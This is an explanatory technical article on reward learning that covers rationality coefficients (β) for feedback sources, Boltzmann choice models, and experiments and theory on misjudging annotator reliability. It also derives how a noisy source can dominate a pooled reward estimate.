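# Estimating how reliable each source of reward feedback is when several are pooled

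## How does a rationality coefficient describe a source of feedback?

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to infer what people want a system to do from the feedback people give. A reward function gives every possible behaviour a number, higher for better, and a robot or chatbot then acts to make that number large. Researchers infer this function because writing it by hand is hard, and small mistakes in it can lead to behaviour that nobody intended. Feedback types include demonstrating the task, comparing two attempts at it, rating one attempt, and pressing a stop button when things go badly. The people, or occasionally models, that supply the feedback are called annotators.

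A source is one feedback type or one annotator, treated as having its own reliability. All sources produce some mistaken feedback, but some produce more than others. Someone using an awkward joystick to steer a robot arm may demonstrate a task badly but still easily pick the better of two videos. Two people watching the same videos may also differ in reliability, for example because one is half asleep. A learner that pools all this feedback has to determine how much weight to give each source. The usual measure is one number per source, the rationality coefficient, written β.

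Much of the work on pooling treats reward learning as Bayesian inference, an approach that goes back to Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), who combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. The learner starts from a prior p(r), which says how plausible each reward function r is before any feedback arrives. A likelihood p(D | r) then says how probable the observed feedback D would be if r were what people really wanted. Bayes' theorem turns the two into a posterior:

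$$p(r \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid r)\,p(r)}{p(D)}$$

Suppose a delivery robot can take route A or route B, and the learner considers only two reward functions, each with a prior probability of one half. Under the first, A is worth 1 more than B; under the second, B is worth 1 more than A. A person now picks A. This makes the first reward function more probable, but how much more depends on how often this person would pick A by mistake if B were the better route. The likelihood has to specify that error rate, and it does so through the rationality coefficient β.

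### The Boltzmann choice rule

According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), the most common model of human feedback in reward learning is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. The options are obvious for a comparison, but much less so for a shove, a sentence or a press of the off switch. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one can interpret all of these as choices too, after specifying two things.

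The first is the choice set C, meaning everything the person could have done instead. The second is a grounding ψ, which maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. Rewards attach only to behaviour, usually to a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), so a sentence has no reward of its own. The grounding gives it one. "Avoid the rug", for instance, stands for all the trajectories that stay off the rug, taken as equally likely, and its reward is their average. When each option stands for a single trajectory, the rule reads

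$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*)))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}$$

At β = 0 every option is equally likely and the choice carries no information about the reward. As β grows, the probability piles up on the best option. In the limit the choice becomes a hard constraint, which rules out every reward function under which some other option would have been better. (Negative values describe a source that prefers the worse option.)

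Jeon and colleagues point out that an implicit choice set is risky because the learner may assume the wrong one. For example, if a robot's controls do not allow it to pass through a gap but the learner assumes they do, the learner will attribute the demonstrator's detour to a dislike of the gap.

### Likelihoods for comparisons, demonstrations and stops

In a comparison the choice set is the two trajectories on show, and each stands for itself. The rule then depends only on the reward gap between them:

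$$P(A \succ B \mid r) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)])}$$

With β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. For a reward gap of 1, it gives the following.

| β | Chance of choosing the better option | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | about 22,000 to 1 |

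A source with β = 0.1 is right only slightly more often than a coin flip, and one with β = 10 is almost always right. In the delivery example, where the prior is even, the middle column also gives the learner's belief that A is the better route after the source picks A. One such answer raises that belief from 0.5 to 0.525 if it comes from the source with β = 0.1, and almost to 1 if it comes from the source with β = 10.

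The formula uses only the product of β and the reward gap, so whether a β of 10 is high or low depends on the scale of the rewards, which is a matter of convention. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) uses a β between −1 and 1, where 1 means the annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, while other work lets β go to infinity.

Demonstrations have two versions. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as one choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, object that when the world is partly random nobody can select a whole trajectory in advance, since people react to what happens along the way. They treat it as a string of choices, one action at a time:

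$$P(\xi \mid r) = \prod_{(s,a) \in \xi} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,b))}$$

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. Papers make different assumptions about the later actions. Ghosal and colleagues use a "soft" value that allows for noise in those actions too, whereas *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) assumes they are optimal.

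The same β can give different error rates in demonstrations and comparisons. Suppose there are four actions at every step, and the best has a Q-value 1 higher than the other three. At β = 1 the demonstrator takes the best action 48 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for the comparison above, because there are more wrong actions to choose from. The chance of ten faultless steps is then about 1 in 1,700, but at β = 10 it rises to 99.9 per cent.

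For stops the field has not settled on a likelihood. In the version by Jeon and colleagues the person has two options, to do nothing or to switch the robot off. Doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was about to follow, and switching it off stands for the trajectory so far with the robot then sitting still until time runs out. A stop is thus a comparison that nobody asked for. Ghosal and colleagues instead suppose that the person sees the whole planned trajectory and picks the moment t at which to end it, out of all the moments from 0 to T:

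$$P(t \mid \xi, r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{0:t}))}{\sum_{k=0}^{T} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{0:k}))}$$

If a plan has three steps worth +1, −2 and −2, stopping after the first step gives a total reward of 1, stopping after the second gives −1, and completing all three gives −3. A person with β = 1 stops after the first step 87 per cent of the time. A person with β = 0.1 does so 40 per cent of the time, which is close to the one in three expected from random choice.

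Baur and colleagues do not model the person's intervention as a choice. In their model, the probability that the person intervenes at each moment rises with a running total of the robot's mistakes, in which older mistakes count for less. A parameter λ sets how unforgiving the person is. Their model of ratings has no β either. It adds noise of a fixed size to the reward, and the rating is whichever of several bands the result falls into. The cutpoints between the bands need not be evenly spaced. So β is the usual coefficient of reliability but not the only possible one. A pooled method needs a likelihood for each source that includes some parameter for noise.

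### Why an exponential?

One might ask why human error should follow this curve and not another. Jeon and colleagues answer with an argument from ignorance. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, that is, settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose all one knows about a person is that the average reward of their choices falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many distributions over the options fit that description. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the most random of them, on the ground that any other would smuggle in information one does not have:

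$$\max_P \; -\sum_{c} P(c)\log P(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c} P(c)\, r(\psi(c)) = \max_{c} r(\psi(c)) - \varepsilon$$

Attaching a multiplier β to the constraint on average reward and setting the derivative with respect to each P(c) to zero gives the Boltzmann rule, in which P(c) is proportional to exp(β r(ψ(c))). The average reward rises steadily with β unless all the options are equally good, so each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. β is infinite when there is no shortfall, zero when the shortfall equals that of a random chooser, and negative when the shortfall is larger than that. For a comparison with a reward gap of 1, the average shortfall equals the chance of a mistake, which is 0.475 at β = 0.1 and 0.269 at β = 1.

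The maximum-entropy argument is useful because it gives β a meaning that does not depend on the exponential looking natural. It does not show that people behave this way, and β corresponds one-to-one with average shortfall only within a single choice set. With β fixed at 1, widening the reward gap between two options from 1 to 10 reduces the average shortfall from 0.269 to 0.0005. Using the same β across questions therefore adds the assumption that mistakes disappear as the stakes grow, which the maximum-entropy argument does not supply.

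Real annotators also make mistakes on easy questions. The system in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which learned from people's comparisons of short video clips, corrects for this by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, whatever the gap. The predicted chance of a right answer then falls from 0.731 to 0.708 at a gap of 1, and it never exceeds 0.95 at any gap.

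### Pooling the sources

Once every piece of feedback has a likelihood, combining them takes one more step. Jeon and colleagues multiply the likelihoods, with a coefficient for each signal. With the prior put in, the pooled posterior is

$$p(r \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \;\propto\; p(r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i)))}{\sum_{c \in C_i} \exp(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c)))}$$

where all the feedback from one source shares that source's β. Go back to the two routes. An annotator with β = 1 says A, and an annotator with β = 0.1 says B. Each answer shifts the log-odds between the two reward functions by β times the gap, so the learner ends up at 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 in favour of A, a probability of 0.71. Ten answers of B from the noisy annotator would bring it back to even. With β̂ = 1 for both (β̂ is the value the learner uses, right or wrong), a single answer each would already have cancelled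 out. The coefficient acts as a weight, then, although the number of answers and the questions behind them count as well.

To Baur and colleagues, the main advantage of this scheme is that designers don't have to weight the feedback types arbitrarily. Given one demonstration and 25 comparisons, a designer who adds up two training losses has no basis for deciding how much each should count. Multiplying the likelihoods sets the weights from the data and the noise models. In one of their simulated gridworlds, which had a cliff, averaging reward functions learned separately from each feedback type produced a policy that scored 54.9 on a scale where 100 is near-optimal, while joint inference scored 100. But the learner in that test had the correct noise parameters. In practice, someone still has to find the β values, which act as weights.

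Computing the posterior is also difficult, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an exact answer exists only in a few special cases. Ghosal and colleagues computed an exact posterior by reducing the space of reward functions to 1,000 points. Baur and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the posterior, and many systems compute only the single most likely reward function.

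Multiplying the probabilities of individual choices is valid only if the choices are independent given the reward. This means that if we knew the true reward function, one person's mistake would not help us predict the next person's. That is a strong assumption, because people can share a bias. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, recall a well-known experiment in which people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist activist than that she is a bank teller, although the first cannot be more probable than the second. If ten annotators all make this mistake, their errors have the same cause, but multiplying their probabilities treats the errors as ten separate pieces of evidence.

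Jeon and colleagues describe another way for independence to fail. Their product of likelihoods is reasonable when the designer decides which feedback type to ask for. When the person decides, their choice of type is also evidence. If they switch the robot off when they could have nudged it aside, that gives information about how bad the alternatives were. Jeon and colleagues therefore model feedback as a two-stage choice, with a further coefficient β₀ for how well people pick the feedback type. They simulated a robot crossing a grid with lava in it and measured regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward. The learner that took the choice of type into account had lower regret than the one that ignored it. The difference grew with β₀ and was zero at β₀ = 0.

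### One coefficient or many

The formula allows each source its own β, and there are good reasons to use that freedom. Ghosal and colleagues argue from difficulty: giving a demonstration can be much harder than answering a comparison, how much harder depends on the task and the interface, and harder feedback should come out noisier. People differ too. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, list expertise, attention, values and consistency as ways in which annotators vary. (Values sit oddly in that list, since a person who wants something else is not making mistakes.)

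Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work tended either to leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or to use one fixed value for every feedback type, often chosen by rule of thumb. The textbook account of reward models for chatbots, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), fits a Bradley–Terry model with no coefficient. Liu and colleagues observe that this standard model treats all annotators as sharing a single preference mechanism. Horter and colleagues still described a fixed β as typical in May 2026, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026) has one β in its general formula for several feedback types.

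Leaving out β can be harmless when there is only one source. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a learner that is free to choose the scale of its rewards can absorb the missing coefficient into that scale. When two sources have different coefficients, no single rescaling fits both. Leaving β out then means assuming that the sources are equally reliable. If they aren't, this assumption can be harmful, most of all when it overestimates people's rationality, as Ghosal and colleagues found.

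## What goes wrong when rationality is misjudged?

Ghosal and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on a wrong β̂, in a study released in 2022 and published at AAAI in June 2023. They first tested each source alone, giving a learner only demonstrations, only comparisons or only stops, and measured how much worse it did when it misjudged the rationality of the person who provided them.

### Experiments with one feedback type

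The simulated world is a grid of 10 by 10 tiles, each in one of four colours, with a goal in the bottom right corner. A reward function consists of four numbers, one per colour, and the learner considers 1,000 candidates. The four numbers always form a vector of length 1. This fixes the scale of the rewards, so the learner cannot compensate for a wrong β̂ by scaling them up or down.

A simulated person with a known β gave five pieces of feedback, and three learners interpreted them. The default learner assumed β̂ = 1. The fitted learner used an estimate from calibration feedback, which the person had given earlier for rewards the learner already knew. The oracle learner used the true β. Each learner then averaged the reward functions under its posterior and followed the best policy for that average. The measure of success was a normalised regret:

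$$\text{regret} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{learned}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{true}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Each R is the true reward collected by one of three policies: one based on the learned reward, a random one, and one based on the true reward. A regret of 0 means that the policy based on the learned reward did as well as the one based on the true reward, and a regret of 1 means that it did no better than the random policy.

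All three feedback types gave the same pattern. When the person's β was far below 1, the default learner overestimated it and had much higher regret than the other two, while the fitted learner had almost the same regret as the oracle. When the person's β was above 1, the default learner underestimated it, but its regret stayed close to the others'. Overestimating β therefore raised regret more than underestimating it did. Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who have no accurate estimate of β to err on the low side, though they tested this only with one source at a time, and pooling raises further problems.

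### What the three propositions prove

Ghosal and colleagues support this advice with three propositions. All three turn out to be weaker than they look.

According to one proposition, if a person always picks the best option, the true reward function maximises the likelihood whatever β̂ the learner uses, so underestimating that person's rationality should do no harm. Even if this were right, it would show only that the true reward function is one maximiser, possibly among many. At β̂ = 0, for instance, every reward function fits equally well.

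The proof also has a gap, because it leaves out the denominator of the choice likelihood, which is a sum over all the options and depends on the reward function. Suppose A is worth 0.1 more than B under the true reward function and 1 more under a rival. An optimal person picks A. At β̂ = 1, that choice has a probability of 0.525 under the true reward function and 0.731 under the rival. An optimal person's feedback can therefore favour a rival that predicts larger gaps between options. A weaker claim does hold. Under the true reward function, an optimal choice is always at least as probable as it would be under random choice.

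The next proposition is that the learner becomes more confident as β̂ rises. Ghosal and colleagues measure confidence by the entropy of the posterior, which is highest when all reward functions are equally probable. Their proof compares only the two extremes. At β̂ = 0 a uniform prior stays uniform, and as β̂ goes to infinity the posterior keeps only the reward functions under which the person's choice was best. Between these extremes, raising β̂ can reduce confidence. With the two reward functions from the last example, the learner gives the rival a probability of 50 per cent at β̂ = 0 and 62 per cent at β̂ = 3, but then moves back towards 50 per cent as β̂ grows, because both reward functions come to predict A with near certainty. The proposition is more reliable in the gridworld, where many candidate reward functions disagree with any given answer and a high β̂ eliminates them.

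The remaining proposition is about mistakes. Suppose the person picks an option c whose true reward falls short of the best available by Δ. Then

$$P(c \mid r^*, \hat\beta) \le \exp(-\hat\beta\,\Delta)$$

where r* is the true reward function. For a shortfall of 1, this ceiling is 0.37 at β̂ = 1 and 0.00005 at β̂ = 10. Ghosal and colleagues describe the likelihood itself as falling exponentially, but only the ceiling has to. If four options are worth 1, 0.9, 0 and 0 and the person picks the second, the probability of that choice rises from 0.25 at β̂ = 0 to 0.40 at β̂ = 3, and then falls to 0.05 at β̂ = 30. The posterior also compares reward functions with one another. A low likelihood hurts the true one only if some rival accounts for the same feedback better.

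### Why overestimating costs more

A small example shows how a learner can come to favor the wrong reward function. A person answers five comparisons, and the learner considers two reward functions, equally probable at the start. Under the true one, the options in each comparison differ by 1, and the person gets four right and one wrong, which is about what β = 1 predicts. Under the other, the option the person chose is ahead by only 0.1 every time.

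| β̂ | Likelihood of the five answers under the true reward | Likelihood under the rival | Learner's belief in the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.040 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.21 | 0.0002 |

At β̂ = 10 the learner is almost certain of the wrong reward function. The four right answers can't make up for the single mistake, because each multiplies the true reward function's likelihood by at most 1, while the mistake multiplies it by 0.00005. At β̂ = 0.1 the learner is very unsure but still gives the true reward function the higher probability.

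Underestimating mostly affects how sure the learner is. Take comparisons in the gridworld, write θ for the vector of four colour values, and let dᵢ record how many more tiles of each colour the chosen route in comparison i covers than the rejected one. The reward gap is then θ·dᵢ. For small β̂ the likelihood of each answer is approximately ½ + β̂(θ·dᵢ)/4, a straight line in the gap. Multiplying these likelihoods and averaging over all unit vectors θ gives

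$$\text{posterior mean of } \theta \;\approx\; \frac{\hat\beta}{8} \sum_i d_i$$

Halving β̂ halves the length of this vector without changing its direction. Regret hardly changes, because the choice between two routes to the goal depends on the relative values of the colours, which the direction determines.

The learned vector's length does affect the reward error, which Ghosal and colleagues also computed. This is the squared distance between the learned vector and the true one. When the default learner underestimated β, its reward error went up but its regret did not. Their explanation is that adding a constant to every colour value can leave behaviour unchanged. But the shrinking vector is enough to explain the increase. The true vector has length 1, so an estimate close to zero has an error close to 1 even if it points in exactly the right direction.

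The advice to guess low on rationality therefore suits a learner that only has to choose the best route. With a low guess, a learner that weighs the learned reward against something with a fixed scale, such as the cost of fuel, would undervalue what the person wants. A learner that uses its uncertainty to decide when to stop asking would keep asking for too long.

### When people are biased rather than noisy

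In these experiments the simulated person was Boltzmann-rational, so the learner could be wrong only about β. Real people also make systematic mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three of these by altering the Bellman update, the recursion that computes a state's value from the immediate reward and the values of the states that may follow.

- **Myopia:** the person discounts later rewards too steeply.
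- **Extremal bias:** the person pays attention mainly to the most intense moment of a trajectory.
- **Optimism:** the person overestimates the chance of good outcomes. With the opposite sign, this becomes pessimism.

The person then made Boltzmann-rational choices with β = 1, but based them on the distorted values. No positive β describes this person correctly. The oracle in this experiment had access to the bias itself.

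For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret under myopia and extremal bias but made no difference under optimism. Even where fitting helped, the fitted learner often had much higher regret than the oracle. With moderate myopia and extremal bias together, regret was 0.37 (standard error 0.12) for the default learner, 0.11 (0.08) for the fitted learner and 0.05 (0.10) for the oracle. The gain from fitting is therefore plausible but not precisely measured, and the difference between the fitted learner and the oracle is within the margin of error. Fitting also helped with myopic comparisons, though even the oracle could recover the reward from a narrower range of biases than with demonstrations. For myopic stops, the improvement was slight and not significant.

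Lowering the noise parameter β̂ makes the learner give less weight to biased feedback, although it does not correct the bias. Ghosal and colleagues checked this by changing the default value for myopic demonstrations. When they lowered it from 1 to 0.5, the default learner performed closer to the fitted one, and when they raised it to 5, the default learner fell further behind.

To find out why optimism was different, they checked how much the fitted β̂ varied between reward functions. It hardly varied for myopia but varied more for optimism, so a value fitted on the calibration rewards could be wrong for the reward the learner was trying to infer. They also computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data from another, between the biased behaviour and Boltzmann-rational behaviour under each candidate reward. Under extreme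 optimism or pessimism, the divergence was high for every candidate, so none of them made the behaviour look Boltzmann-rational.

A good fit is not sufficient either. With very strong myopia, β̂ was stable and the divergences were close to zero, yet the fitted learner did worse than the oracle. All the candidate rewards fitted about equally well, so the behaviour carried little information about which one was true.

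Horter and colleagues later tested this in a very different setting, training language models on preferences between answers. They simulated annotators who, three times out of four, preferred the answer reflecting a cognitive bias, such as the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem. They then trained reward models with β̂ fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. On the larger of their two datasets, all the resulting language models gave the correct answer only about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent for the model before this training. Setting β̂ low did not prevent this, because a learner with any positive β̂ follows the labels to some degree, and most of the labels favoured the biased answer.

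Giving each comparison its own β̂ did work, raising accuracy to 67.6 per cent. Another language model estimated how likely it was that the preferred answer reflected a bias, and suspicious comparisons got less weight. But the gain depended on how well that model detected the bias. For the four kinds of bias it detected less than 55 per cent of the time, accuracy improved by at most one percentage point. The annotators were simulated, so the result shows that a single β̂ can fail badly when annotators share a bias, but it doesn't show how common such data are.

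### The user study

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, aged 21 to 58, in the same gridworld. Each person saw five reward functions, one at a time, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps a second and having the marker keep moving in its last direction when the player pressed nothing. People had unlimited time for the comparisons, and the screen showed how long each trajectory spent on each colour.

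For each person, the analysis held out one of five reward functions at a time, estimated β from the other four, and tried to infer the one held out. With seven people, this gave 35 trials. A third arm of the study let the learner choose both the type of feedback and the question.

| Feedback | Fitted β̂ against β̂ = 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Fitted better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
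| Learner chooses between the two | Fitted better | 0.0001 |

People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so β̂ = 1 underestimated their rationality. This did no detectable harm, which agrees with the simulations, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

The small p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 35 trials come from only seven people and trials from the same person are likely to resemble each other. Everyone also gave all 25 demonstrations before the 25 comparisons, so part of the difference in quality could come from practice. The study does show that fitting β can help with real human mistakes when one feedback type is much harder than the other. But the researchers built that difference in difficulty into the interface, so we cannot infer from it how far apart demonstrations and comparisons usually are. In the arm where the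 learner chose its queries, β̂ affected both which questions it asked and how it interpreted the answers, so we cannot tell which effect mattered more.

### How wrong can a model of people be?

β is only one part of a model of human behaviour, and the rest will be wrong too. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in such a model leads to a small error in the learned reward. (Anca Dragan is an author of both studies.) They considered a learner that sees demonstrations and picks the single most likely reward function.

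In the worst case, a nearly correct model of a person's behaviour can still lead to a badly wrong learned reward. When actions are continuous, a person's behaviour can provably be as close as you like to the assumed model, in every state and for every reward function, without preventing this error. For example, suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers are better. The learner sees one action, 1, and concludes that θ is close to 1. But suppose θ is really close to 0, and people with such a θ greatly overrate a very narrow range of actions around 1. If the range is narrow enough, this quirk barely changes the overall distribution of their actions, but it produced the one action that the learner saw.

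Hong and colleagues regard such cases as contrived, since the quirk has to sit exactly where the data are. They therefore looked for conditions that rule them out. Their main condition is strong log-concavity: the logarithm of each action's probability has to curve downwards, by at least an amount c, as the reward parameters change. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Under this condition

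$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi) \big]$$

θ̃ is the learned reward and θ* the true one, while π* is the person's actual behaviour and π̃ the assumed model of that behaviour. The average on the right is over the states the person visits. Halving the error in the model halves the bound on the reward error.

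The KL divergence on the right-hand side of the inequality is asymmetric, much like the findings about β. For a comparison with a reward gap of 1, the divergence is 4.06 if the person's β is 0.1 and the learner assumes 10, but 0.64 if the person's β is 10 and the learner assumes 0.1. Underestimating β can never push the divergence for a comparison above 0.69, because even β̂ = 0 gives the chosen option a probability of one half, whereas overestimating β can push it arbitrarily high. This asymmetry is only suggestive, since c also depends on β̂ and the inequality gives an upper bound on the error, not the error itself.

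Hong and colleagues found in experiments that the reward error grew gradually as the model of the person got worse, with no sign of sudden failure. They saw this with simulated people in small gridworlds who were myopic or underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and again in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad and the learner has to infer where the pad is. They also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players, and the reward error fell as they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy. This is encouraging, but the better model came from the same behaviour it had to explain, and the reward had only one unknown number.

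One of the Lunar Lander tests simulated a demonstrator who was still learning the game, and the error grew gradually there too. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives a reason not to generalise from this result. If we know only that a demonstrator's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time, we can infer which action it prefers in each state, but nothing general about how it ranks the others. Guarantees about the whole reward function need a stronger assumption, such as Boltzmann rationality.

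Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the optimistic half of Hong and colleagues' argument. They point out that the squared distance between two reward functions can be tiny when the functions rank policies in opposite orders, and huge when they rank them identically. They also note that Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and leave open how often log-concavity holds. Using a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the reward. I think their objection to the distance measure is right, and it also applies to the gridworld results, where reward error and regret did not move together. Their results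 do not show that large errors are typical, because they are worst-case guarantees.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that, for the Boltzmann model, a wrong β is the only kind of error that leaves the ranking of policies intact when the learner has unlimited demonstrations from one source. If the person's β is 1 and the learner assumes 10, it infers rewards a tenth of their true size, in the right proportions. There is no such guarantee for a wrong discount rate or wrong beliefs about what actions lead to, which are the errors behind myopia and optimism. This fits the simulations of biased people, in which tuning β helped with some biases but often still fell short of the oracle.

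This differs from the finding that overestimating β is so harmful because the conditions differ. The theorem allows rewards of any size and assumes unlimited data, which average out a person's mistakes, while the learners in the gridworld had five pieces of feedback and reward vectors of fixed length.

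## When does the noisiest source dominate the pooled reward?

β̂ sets how strongly the learner updates on each answer. When several sources are pooled, it also sets each source's weight relative to the others, and a noisy source can outweigh a reliable one.

Suppose a robot can go left or right, and the true reward for going left is 0.4 higher. The learner considers two reward functions, one that puts left ahead by 0.4 and one that puts right ahead by the same amount. Source A has β = 1 and compares the routes 100 times. Source B has β = 0.1 and compares them 1,000 times. A is correct 60 per cent of the time and B 51 per cent. Each answer shifts the log-odds by β̂ times the reward gap, so the learner is in effect counting votes weighted by β̂.

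Using A's votes alone, the learner favours the wrong route about 2.2 per cent of the time. Adding B's thousand votes, most of them correct, raises this to 11.5 per cent if the learner uses β̂ = 1 for both sources. With the correct β̂ for each source, the error rate is 1.7 per cent, lower than with A alone, so B's votes are useful and the harm comes from weighting them wrongly.

### What sets a source's weight

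Most reward functions have more than one unknown number, so a general formula is useful. The derivation below does not come from any of the papers cited here. It is an approximation for comparisons, and it assumes that

- the reward is linear, so that the reward gap in a comparison is θ·d, where θ is the vector of reward parameters and d is the difference between the two options' features;
- β̂ times the gap is small, roughly 1 or less;
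- all sources answer questions drawn from the same distribution (a shared design);
- the prior is weak compared with the data, and the sources' mistakes are independent.

Source s answers n_s comparisons, with true rationality β_s and assumed rationality β̂_s. Its choices follow a reward θ_s, which is the true reward unless the source is biased. Write y = 1 if it picks the first option and y = −1 if it picks the second. For small gaps, the log-likelihood of one answer is

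$$\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\hat\beta_s\, y\, \theta\cdot d}} \;\approx\; -\log 2 + \frac{\hat\beta_s\, y\,(\theta\cdot d)}{2} - \frac{\hat\beta_s^2(\theta\cdot d)^2}{8}$$

The average value of y is about β_s(θ_s·d)/2, because a more rational source picks the better option more consistently. Substituting this, averaging over the questions and adding up the sources gives

$$L(\theta) \;\approx\; \text{constant} + \sum_s n_s\left[\frac{\hat\beta_s\beta_s\,\theta^{\top}M\theta_s}{4} - \frac{\hat\beta_s^2\,\theta^{\top}M\theta}{8}\right]$$

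where M is the average of ddᵀ over the shared design. Setting the derivative to zero makes M cancel, and the pooled estimate is

$$\hat\theta \;\approx\; \frac{\sum_s n_s\,\hat\beta_s\,\beta_s\,\theta_s}{\sum_s n_s\,\hat\beta_s^2}$$

In the numerator, each source pulls the estimate towards its own θ_s with strength n·β̂·β. The denominator is the same for every source, so it affects the size of the learned reward but not whose preferences that reward reflects. The denominator also measures how much information the learner attributes to each source, which grows as n·β̂² because the curvature of the log-likelihood does, whereas the information a source actually supplies grows as n·β².

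These quantities come apart for A and B when the learner uses β̂ = 1 for both.

| | A | B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real information, n·β² | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Credited information, n·β̂² | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Pull on the estimate, n·β̂·β | 100 | 100 | 50% |

B supplies only 9 per cent of the actual information, although the learner's model implies that it supplies 91 per cent. B's share of the influence on the pooled reward falls between these figures, at 50 per cent, because random answers mostly cancel out.

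If B is noisy but unbiased, its pull is at least in the right direction, and the harm comes from the noise it adds. Each answer adds a random error proportional to β̂, so the variance of the total error grows as the sum of n·β̂². Dividing the square of the total pull by this variance gives the value of the pool, measured in comparisons by a source with β = 1:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \;=\; \frac{\left(\sum_s n_s\,\hat\beta_s\,\beta_s\right)^2}{\sum_s n_s\,\hat\beta_s^2}$$

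For A and B with β̂ = 1, this is 200²/1,100, so the pool of 1,100 answers is worth about 36 of A's comparisons, fewer than the 100 that A supplies alone. With the correct β̂ values, the pool is worth 110, the maximum.

If B is also biased, so that θ_B differs from the true reward, B's pull on the learned reward is itself harmful. Suppose the robot's owner wants it to stay off the flower beds, but B's annotators care only about speed. The annotators' preferences get about 9 per cent of the pull with the correct β̂ values, but 50 per cent with β̂ = 1 for both sources. The robot then learns an even compromise between what its owner wants and what B's annotators like.

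The approximation is fairly accurate in this example. If every comparison has a true gap of 1, the formula gives an inferred gap of 0.18 for the pooled learner, and an exact calculation gives 0.175. The approximation becomes unreliable when β̂ times the gap is large, and the error then tends to favour the noisy source. When β̂ times the gap is 5, one mistake has about 148 times as much influence on the estimate as one right answer, and a noisy source makes many more mistakes.

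### Does it still help to guess low?

When a learner pools several sources, multiplying every β̂ by the same number changes the numerator and denominator of n_eff by the same factor, so the value of the pool depends only on the ratios between the β̂ values. The advice from Ghosal and colleagues to guess low on β therefore needs a qualification, because lowering every β̂ by the same factor leaves n_eff unchanged.

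| β̂ for A | β̂ for B | What the learner gets wrong | B's pull | Value of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Nothing | 9% | 110 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Both ten times too low | 9% | 110 |
| 1 | 0.01 | B ten times too low | 1% | 102 |
| 1 | 1 | B ten times too high | 50% | 36 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | A ten times too low | 50% | 36 |

The last row shows a problem with the advice. A cautious designer who knows that β lies between 0.1 and 1 might use 0.1 for every source to avoid overestimating any of them. This follows the advice, but it underestimates the reliable source, which gives B, the noisy one, exactly as much control as overestimating B would.

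A low shared value does make the learner less confident, but only if something fixes the scale of the rewards.

When sources are pooled, it is still safer to set a doubtful source's β̂ low relative to the others. Underestimating B can lose at most the information in its 10 comparisons, whereas overestimating it can also lose most of the information from A. In this example, adding B's answers does more harm than good once the learner takes B to be more than 22 per cent as rational as A. The true figure is 10 per cent, so overestimating it by slightly more than a factor of two is enough.

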